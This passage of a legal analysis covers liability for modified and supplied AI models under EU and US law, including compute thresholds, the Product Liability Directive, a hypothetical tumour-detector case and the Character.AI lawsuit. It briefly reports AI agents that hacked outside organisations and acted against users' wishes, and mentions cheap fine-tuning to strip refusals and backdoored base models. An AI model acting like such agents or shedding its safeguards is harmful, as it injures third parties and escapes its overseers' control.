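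Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, setting out what information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. A small firm that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model would therefore need an agreement with a developer it may never have contacted. The article has no provision for cases where the developer does not respond.

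### The one-third threshold

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that try to define when someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such an effect when the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

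A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Take an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Firm B fine-tunes it to detect tumours, using 20,000 scans that take up 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. Someone else trains the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests, with three passes through 5,000 examples of the same length.

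| Training | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 100% |
| Threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 33.3% |
| Firm B's tumour detector | 60 million | 2.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.0004% |
| Removing refusals | 15 million | 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.0001% |

The figure of 5,000 examples is invented, but researchers have removed refusals from models cheaply, as Williams and colleagues noted in the debate over regulating modifiers. Even a thousand times as much training would use only 0.1% of the original compute. The threshold is based on how much compute a modifier used, which has little to do with how dangerous the resulting model is.

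It is less certain that the person who removed the refusals has no duties as a model provider. Regulators assess significant changes case by case, and the one-third figure only creates a presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A regulator could argue that removing a powerful model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. The modifier could cite the European Commission's *General FAQ* in reply, which treats a modifier as a provider only above one third. Even a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

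The threshold is relative, so it rises with the compute used to train the original model. If a developer used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a modifier could use up to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> without exceeding it. That is 33 times the compute at which a model trained from scratch can count as general-purpose. A chain of modifiers might also avoid the threshold even when their combined compute exceeds it. If three firms in turn each add 30% of the original compute, and regulators judge each firm separately, the final model has had 90% more training compute than the original, but no firm has exceeded the threshold.

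Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for one with systemic risk. For the model in the table, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly a seventh of the relative threshold. A modifier could therefore have more duties only because the original developer kept its training details secret.

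Some real modifications exceed the threshold. Cursor's vice-president suggested that the base model accounts for only a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor used three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the threshold.

The Commission defends the high threshold mainly on the grounds that it spares ordinary businesses. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. A compute threshold is also easy to apply, whereas testing every fine-tuned model for danger would be expensive. A rule that also applied to anyone who knowingly removes safeguards, as Williams and colleagues propose, would cover the case in the table's last row without burdening Firm B.

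### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The main reasons given in its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), are that technical standards and the national bodies that supervise and certify AI systems were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act and 12 months for regulated products.

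| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, and measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| New prohibitions on AI-generated sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
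| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, so its rules on modifiers and suppliers take effect only on the last two dates. According to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the Omnibus left some duties unchanged, including the duty to disclose AI interactions.

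The new prohibitions cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who did not consent. A provider may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it. According to the Regulation's explanatory recitals, the safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The maker of an image generator is therefore expected to block prompts written to evade its safeguards, but perhaps not to stop a user who retrains the model. A deployer who uses any system to make such material also breaks the law.

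Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission began asking model developers about their safety practices within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Uuk cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those asked.

Makers of medical devices may never have to fulfil all the postponed duties. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, including those in Article 25.

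### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured person no right to damages. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, gives people that right when a defective product harms them, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that first reach the market or enter use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved this date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 law that the directive replaces.

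The Directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or reaches them another way. Its recitals, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces, list AI systems as an example of software. A component is any item, tangible or not, integrated into or connected to a product, so a base model inside a medical app is probably one. The articles do not settle whether a training dataset is also a component.

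A manufacturer is liable for its whole product, including defective components that it built in or allowed others to build in. The maker of a component is also liable if that component made the product defective. When several companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the full sum from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others. A contract cannot take away the injured person's rights.

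Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into use, becomes liable as its manufacturer. European law therefore has three tests for people who change somebody else's AI:

| Test | What it looks at | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Significant change to a general-purpose model (AI Act) | Mainly whether the modifier used over a third of the original compute | The modifier is the provider of a model |
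| Substantial modification of a high-risk system (AI Act) | Whether an unplanned change affects compliance or the intended purpose | The modifier is the provider of the system |
| Substantial modification of a product (Product Liability Directive) | Whether product-safety rules treat the change as substantial or, if they set no threshold, whether it was unforeseen and created or increased a danger | The modifier is liable as a manufacturer |

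Only the test for models is based on the amount of compute used. A fine-tune that uses little compute but removes a safeguard could therefore make someone liable for injuries without giving them any duties as a model provider.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder to apply to a model, because ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter. A developer who trained only an add-on could show that the base model's parameters had not changed, but the add-on would still influence every answer.

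A modification counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. An open licence lets anyone modify the model, so a modifier might argue that the original developer consented and remains responsible. Courts will have to decide whether such general permission is enough. If it is, developers who publish open models could be liable for changes they never knew about.

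The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A release can be commercial even if it is free, because the Directive's definition of supplying a product includes supplying it free of charge. A volunteer's model would usually be exempt, but a model that a company publishes to attract customers probably would not be.

### Evidence and presumptions

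The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A patient without access to a model or its training data often could not do this, so the Directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present evidence, such as a training log, in an understandable form.

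Courts must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them. They presume a defect if any of these conditions is met:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation as well. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because the technology is complex.

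Many of the high-risk requirements that could trigger the second presumption do not apply yet. Until August 2028, a patient harmed by a medical AI system will have to rely on breaches of medical-device law instead.

### National versions of the Directive

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, by late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, and its new law applies from 9 December, according to Hesse's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Delays matter to claimants because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive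 directly against a private company.

National laws also differ on a disputed defence that lets a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland excludes it. If a base model passed a hidden trait to a medical product through subliminal learning, and no existing test could have found it, the manufacturer might escape liability in Germany but not in Finland. A manufacturer could not use the defence merely because it had failed to read the research on backdoors, since the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered with the knowledge of the time, not on what the company knew.

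Finland and Sweden have also proposed easing the conditions for the presumption that helps claimants with complex cases. Reed Smith doubts this is clearly lawful, because the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

### A missed tumour

Suppose Firm A, a large American company, publishes the open model from the compute table, a model that can describe images in words. Firm B, a German company with 15 employees, fine-tunes it on scans from Hospital C to detect tumours and starts selling the detector in January 2027. In March, a clinic runs a patient's chest scan through the detector, which finds nothing. A radiologist looks briefly at the scan and agrees. Nine months later, another scan shows a tumour that was already visible on the March scan. The patient needs harsher treatment than she would have in March, and her losses come to €300,000.

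Under the AI Act, Firm A is the provider of a general-purpose model. If the model poses no systemic risk, Firm A owes Firm B no documentation, because it published the parameters under an open licence. If the model had only sorted images into categories and not generated text, it would probably not have counted as general-purpose. Firm B is the provider of the detector but is far below the threshold for becoming a model provider. Firm B's duties for high-risk systems and the clinic's duties as a deployer don't begin until August 2028, so medical-device law is the main safeguard until then.

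The patient's simplest claim is against Firm B under the German law that implements the Product Liability Directive. She does not have to know whether the fault came from Firm A's model, Hospital C's scans or Firm B's training. She could also claim against Firm A, but she would have to show that the base model was defective and made the detector defective. Any claim against the clinic would rest on ordinary German medical negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

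No detector finds every tumour, so missing this one does not prove a defect. The patient submits both scans and an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible in March, and the court orders Firm B to disclose its test results. Firm B promises in its instructions that the detector finds 94% of tumours, but the tests show that it finds only 70% on scans from the type of machine the clinic uses. A court would probably call that a defect, because it must consider how a manufacturer presents a product and, if the product is meant to prevent harm, whether the product prevented it.

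The same figures help show whether the defect caused the miss. Out of 100 such tumours, Firm B's detector misses 30, and a detector as good as promised would miss 6. If those 6 are among the 30, the defect caused the other 24 misses, or 80%. The defect therefore probably caused this miss, and the court presumes that it also caused the patient's injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Firm B can still try to prove that treatment in March would have had the same result.

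Firm B cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The patient therefore does not have to claim a share from each party. But a small company can have to pay the whole €300,000 for an error that a doctor should have caught, unless German law lets it recover some of the money from the clinic.

Firm B could also seek money from Firm A. The Directive leaves claims between companies largely to national law, so the presumptions that helped the patient may not help Firm B. But Firm B can test whether Firm A's model contributed to the problem by fine-tuning a different base model on Hospital C's scans and checking the new detector on images from the clinic's type of machine. If the detection rate rises to 94%, Firm A's model contributed. If it stays at 70%, it is more likely that Hospital C's scans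 included few or none from such machines.

Firm B might recover nothing even if it showed convincingly, with a rise to 94%, that a different base model would have found the tumour. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A component maker also escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, so Firm A could argue that the fault lay in Firm B's decision to use a general model for tumours.

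Small changes to the facts would shift the loss to someone else:

| Change to the case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Volunteers released the base model non-commercially | The Directive does not cover them, so neither the patient nor Firm B can claim from them under it |
| Firm B goes bankrupt | The patient must prove a defect in Firm A's model or claim against the clinic |
| A large scanner manufacturer builds in Firm B's detector | The patient can also claim from the manufacturer, which cannot recover from Firm B if Firm B was a small enterprise and their contract waived that right |
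| The clinic retrained the detector without Firm B's consent | The clinic may be liable as a manufacturer |

If nobody can pay, a member state may compensate the patient through a national scheme, but the Directive does not require it to have one.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to give claimants some help with evidence and causation in claims over harm caused by someone's fault. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

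Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI model to a phone charger that explodes, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, some of which have not yet taken effect.

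The Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a phone charger when it injures someone, so the charger is not the best argument for a new law. But the Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data. If police in Europe wrongly arrested someone as Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, the Directive would not compensate that person for the time in a cell unless it caused a medically recognised psychological injury. It also would not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into. Both would have to claim under national fault laws, without the Directive's presumptions.

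Kokalari's reply does not fully answer this point, because the AI Act can prevent harm but does not compensate anyone for it. A better objection to a second liability law is that nobody yet knows how well the first one works. Courts have not applied the new presumptions, and more rules could add costs before anyone has shown they are needed.

Harm during testing is another gap. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers AI testing and development, after incidents in which companies' AI agents attacked outside organisations. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The Product Liability Directive covers only products that have reached the market or entered use, so it may not cover an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory.

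Small companies, by contrast, worry that the rules are already too demanding. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, considers the Product Liability Directive more important for small software makers than the AI Act, because they will be liable even when they are not at fault, as manufacturers of physical goods are. A firm the size of Firm B could insure itself, if insurers are willing to cover a model whose training data neither they nor the firm can inspect. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of such insurance.

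## Suing the upstream supplier in the United States: the Character.AI case

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's Product Liability Directive. People harmed by an AI product mostly rely on rules that state courts developed for cars, drugs and machines. They generally have to prove their case without the EU's presumptions of defect and causation. A lawsuit in Florida tested whether those rules apply to a company further up the supply chain.

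Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with characters played by a language model, in April 2023. The app was then officially rated for ages 12 and over. He used it heavily for about ten months and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of her claims proceed. Its ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), sets out the facts as Garcia alleged them.

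### Google's alleged role

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI almost a year later. In May 2023, Google began supplying the company with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in return for a loan note that Google could convert into shares. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model. Google also rehired the founders.

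The licence deal followed Sewell's death by about five months, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The case against Google therefore rested mainly on the cloud service and on the allegation that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google". Garcia made this allegation "on information and belief", meaning she believed it but could not yet prove it. A Google spokesperson denied it in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, saying the company did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

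Google and the other defendants had filed motions to dismiss. To rule on such a motion, a judge looks only at the written complaint, assumes that the facts it alleges are true, and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. The ruling is therefore not a finding that Google built any part of the app or that the app caused Sewell's death. To win at trial, Garcia would have needed evidence of both, such as Google's development records. In January 2026 the companies reportedly agreed to settle, so the case ended without a trial.

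### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability makes even a careful manufacturer pay for a defect, but it applies only to products. The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service and that its output is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

The district court separated the app's design from the ideas in its conversations. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but Garcia also complained that the app did not verify ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms and often insisted they were real people. The judge let her product claims proceed where they concerned such design choices. An earlier Florida ruling took a similar approach to Lyft's app, after a pedestrian claimed its design had distracted the driver who hit them.

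The judge was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, which left the defendants free to raise the free speech argument again. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and postponed deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders.

### The component-parts doctrine

Google had not sold the app, so Garcia relied on the component-parts doctrine. In Florida, a supplier can be liable for harm from a finished product in either of two situations:

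- The component was itself defective, and it caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A company that merely sells a sound part is not liable when the buyer uses it badly.

Garcia first had to show that Google had supplied a component. The judge held that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly, would not be enough. In an earlier case, a court had similarly refused to treat a brand-name drug's label as a component supplied by the brand's manufacturers when makers of generic drugs copied it. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's development, and the judge found this allegation sufficient.

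The judge pointed to the cloud service as evidence of substantial participation. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge contrasted this with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found that joint design alone was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car.

This part of the reasoning is open to challenge. Supplying the computers that run a model is different from deciding how an app should use it, and the seat maker arguably had more influence over the finished car than a cloud provider has over a chatbot. The allegation that Google's own technology was inside the app was probably more important, and would have been harder to prove.

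The defect Garcia alleged also fits the second situation better than the first. She objected to how human the model seemed. That quality may be harmless in a tool for novelists but dangerous in a companion app open to 12-year-olds, so it is hard to call the model defective without considering the product that uses it.

The doctrine would treat the makers of the medical-notes app differently depending on how they worked together:

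| What Firm A and Firm B did | Was Firm A's component defective? | Did Firm A substantially participate? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm B trained its own model using methods that Firm A had published | Firm A supplied no component | No |
| Firm B downloaded Firm A's open model, which contained a backdoor | Yes | Probably not |
| Firm B downloaded a sound model and fine-tuned it badly | No | Probably not |
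| Firm A's engineers helped Firm B adapt a sound model to medical notes | No | Possibly |

In the second row, a patient would still have to show that the backdoor caused the wrong note, and in the last row, that the adaptation made the app defective. Either way, the patient has to prove where the fault arose, which is usually impossible without the firms' records. If the lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, the patient can demand those records and question employees under oath.

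### Helping someone else do harm

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. This claim requires that Character Technologies committed a wrong, and that Google actually knew about the wrong and substantially assisted it. Google would not be liable on this claim if it had only been careless in failing to notice the wrong.

The judge found the allegation of knowledge plausible because Google's employees had researched the dangers of its language models, and internal reports had described problems with LaMDA. Those reports concerned Google's own model, so at trial Garcia would have had to show that Google also knew Character.AI was defective.

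On whether Google had assisted Character Technologies, the judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case in which ISIS had used social media platforms like any other user. Google's cloud service was available only to sophisticated customers, and Garcia alleged that Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' needs. By this reasoning, a host that offers every customer the same access to a model has a better defence than one that builds a custom service for one company.

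The knowledge requirement could discourage safety research, because a company that never studied its model's dangers would leave less evidence of what it knew. Negligence claims reduce the advantage of not investigating, because they cover risks that a company should have foreseen. The judge also allowed Garcia's negligence claims.

### When nobody can identify the source

Garcia knew which companies to sue. Some claimants can show that one of several companies caused the harm, but not which one. American courts have developed two exceptions to the usual burden of proof for such cases.

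The first is alternative liability, from the California Supreme Court's 1948 decision in *Summers v. Tice*. Two hunters carelessly fired towards Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Only one of them had caused the injury, whereas the philosophers' hunters in the first section each fired a fatal shot. Nobody could tell which hunter had fired the pellet, so the court made each liable unless he could prove that it was not his.

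Suppose Hospitals C and D both carelessly sent unchecked records to Firm B, which has since deleted both batches. A single false entry in one of the batches caused the app's error. A court could apply *Summers* and require each hospital to prove that the entry was not in its records. But the rule would not help if only one hospital had been careless, because the careful hospital would then have to prove its innocence. The rule is also unnecessary if either dataset alone was enough to cause the fault, as in the two-dataset example in the section on training data, because many courts would treat both as causes.

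Market-share liability extends the idea to a whole industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant developed tumours years after her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

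Suppose a claimant wins $1 million:

| Manufacturer | Market share | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 |
| B | 30% | $300,000 |
| C | 10% | $100,000 |
| Companies that no longer exist | 10% | Nothing |

The claimant collects $900,000, because California later made clear that each company pays only its own share. Company A might not have made the pills that injured this claimant, but over many cases its payments roughly match the harm its pills caused. If 1,000 women each lose $1 million, A's pills will have injured about 500 of them. A pays half of each of the 1,000 claims, which costs the same as paying 500 claims in full.

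This works because all the companies made DES to the same formula, so each pill was equally dangerous whoever made it. AI models differ in how often they fail. Suppose that three models share a market and nobody can tell which one produced a harmful error:

| Model | Share of use | Harmful errors per million uses | Share of harm caused | Share of damages under *Sindell* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 1 | 25% | 50% |
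| Y | 30% | 1 | 15% | 30% |
| Z | 20% | 6 | 60% | 20% |

Model Z causes 60% of the harm, but its developer pays only 20% of the damages, while the developers of the two safer models pay twice what they should. Courts have often refused to apply market-share liability to asbestos for a similar reason, since some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others. Several states have rejected this form of liability even for DES.

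Market-share liability also addresses a different kind of uncertainty from the one in most AI supply chains. With the pills, the uncertainty was about which manufacturer had made them. Firm B usually knows who its suppliers are, but not how Firm A's model and the hospitals' records combined in the app to cause the error, and market shares can't show that. The rule would fit better if several companies had sold identical copies of one faulty dataset and the buyer could no longer tell which company had supplied its copy.

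### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system acted by itself and so broke the causal link between them and the harm. These defendants can still dispute causation on other grounds, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

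The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for state legislators, calls the law "largely preemptive" because no defendant had yet tested the defence in court. Its example is a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car running the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. Under the law, the company cannot escape liability by blaming the software's "decision" to accelerate, but it can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

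TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the law would in effect create strict liability. That seems overstated, because a plaintiff must still prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective. Its other, stronger objection was that the law does not explain how courts should judge causation and fault when several parties contributed to an AI system.

Srinivasan (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents from different developers that work together without direct human authorisation, and lists three ways to divide liability. Suppose agents from three developers jointly cause a $900,000 loss, the developers are equally at fault, and one of them is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full sum from either of the other two. If each developer pays only for its own share of the fault, the injured person gets $600,000.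 The third option is to presume that the developer of the agent that directed the others is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise. Srinivasan also wants a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, and standards for connecting each agent to its developer. Without these, even a clear rule for dividing liability might be impossible to apply.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

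The bill's definition of design includes fine-tuning and choosing training data, so Firm B could be liable for carelessly choosing Hospital C's records. In a claim over careless design, a court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what was wrong if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one was not solely due to other causes. That would help a patient who knows the app failed but cannot say which component was responsible.

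The clinic, as deployer, could usually leave the lawsuit once a solvent developer was before the court. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the clinic might have to pay in its place. The clinic would also become liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the product or substantially modified it. A clinic that used a model from an overseas laboratory would therefore take on more risk than one that bought from a large American company.

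The bill's definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Anyone who publishes an open-weight model can anticipate that people will fine-tune it, possibly to stop it refusing requests. A deployer who fine-tuned the model might therefore argue that the change was not a substantial modification, although a court could still count that deployer as a developer.

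The bill is also unclear about how to divide damages. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability makes each party liable for the whole sum, which is hard to reconcile with paying for only a portion. The clause does not mention harm caused by two developers, such as Firms A and B.

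The National Law Review points out that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, which could be unfair to developers who had no chance to adapt.

The Senate returned to the subject in 2026 because AI agents had hacked outside organisations. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley had announced a new bill the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

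Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Claimants could therefore have to prove more under the new bill than under the AI LEAD Act. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers instead. He said that existing civil law could cover many cases, but that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

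Other efforts were less advanced. Senators had discussed requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and letting the commerce secretary demand proof (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

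*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt current law covers agents that act against their users' wishes. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. A policy that relies on lawsuits can work only if courts accept the claims. *Garcia* is a limited precedent because a district court's ruling does not bind other courts and few model suppliers have such close ties to their customers.

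### Arguments against upstream liability

One objection is that liability could discourage companies from publishing open models. Suppose companies build 100,000 products on a free model, and each product has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million claim against the model's developer. The developer can expect ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, with no income from the model to pay for them. A developer that sells the same model could cover the cost by charging another $100 per product each year. The developer of the free model might stop offering it even if its benefits far exceeded $10 million a year.

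Lawfare makes the related argument that society may benefit when developers release AI systems with known limitations, so users should be responsible for harm when they understand the risks and can decide whether to accept them. But this does not hold for complex systems whose risks users cannot judge, and it doesn't help people who never chose to use the system, such as the patient whose doctor relied on the app.

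Suppliers also have little control over what customers do with a model. The component-parts doctrine already reflects this by protecting the maker of a non-defective component who did not substantially participate in designing the product. Florida's negligence law requires that a defendant be in a position to control the risk. The publisher of an open-weight model, like Alibaba with Qwen, would rarely meet that condition after release. Strict liability for every later use would go much further than either rule. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and liability only for failing to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute.

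American courts generally do not let a claimant collect more compensation than the total loss. This rule addresses another of the critics' worries, that a claimant could recover twice by suing both the supplier and the seller. If a patient loses $1 million and Firm B pays all of it, Firm A owes the patient no further compensation, though Firm B may ask Firm A to contribute. Most of the duplication is in the firms' costs, since both may have to hire lawyers and insure against the same $1 million loss. They could save money by agreeing in advance which firm will insure the app.
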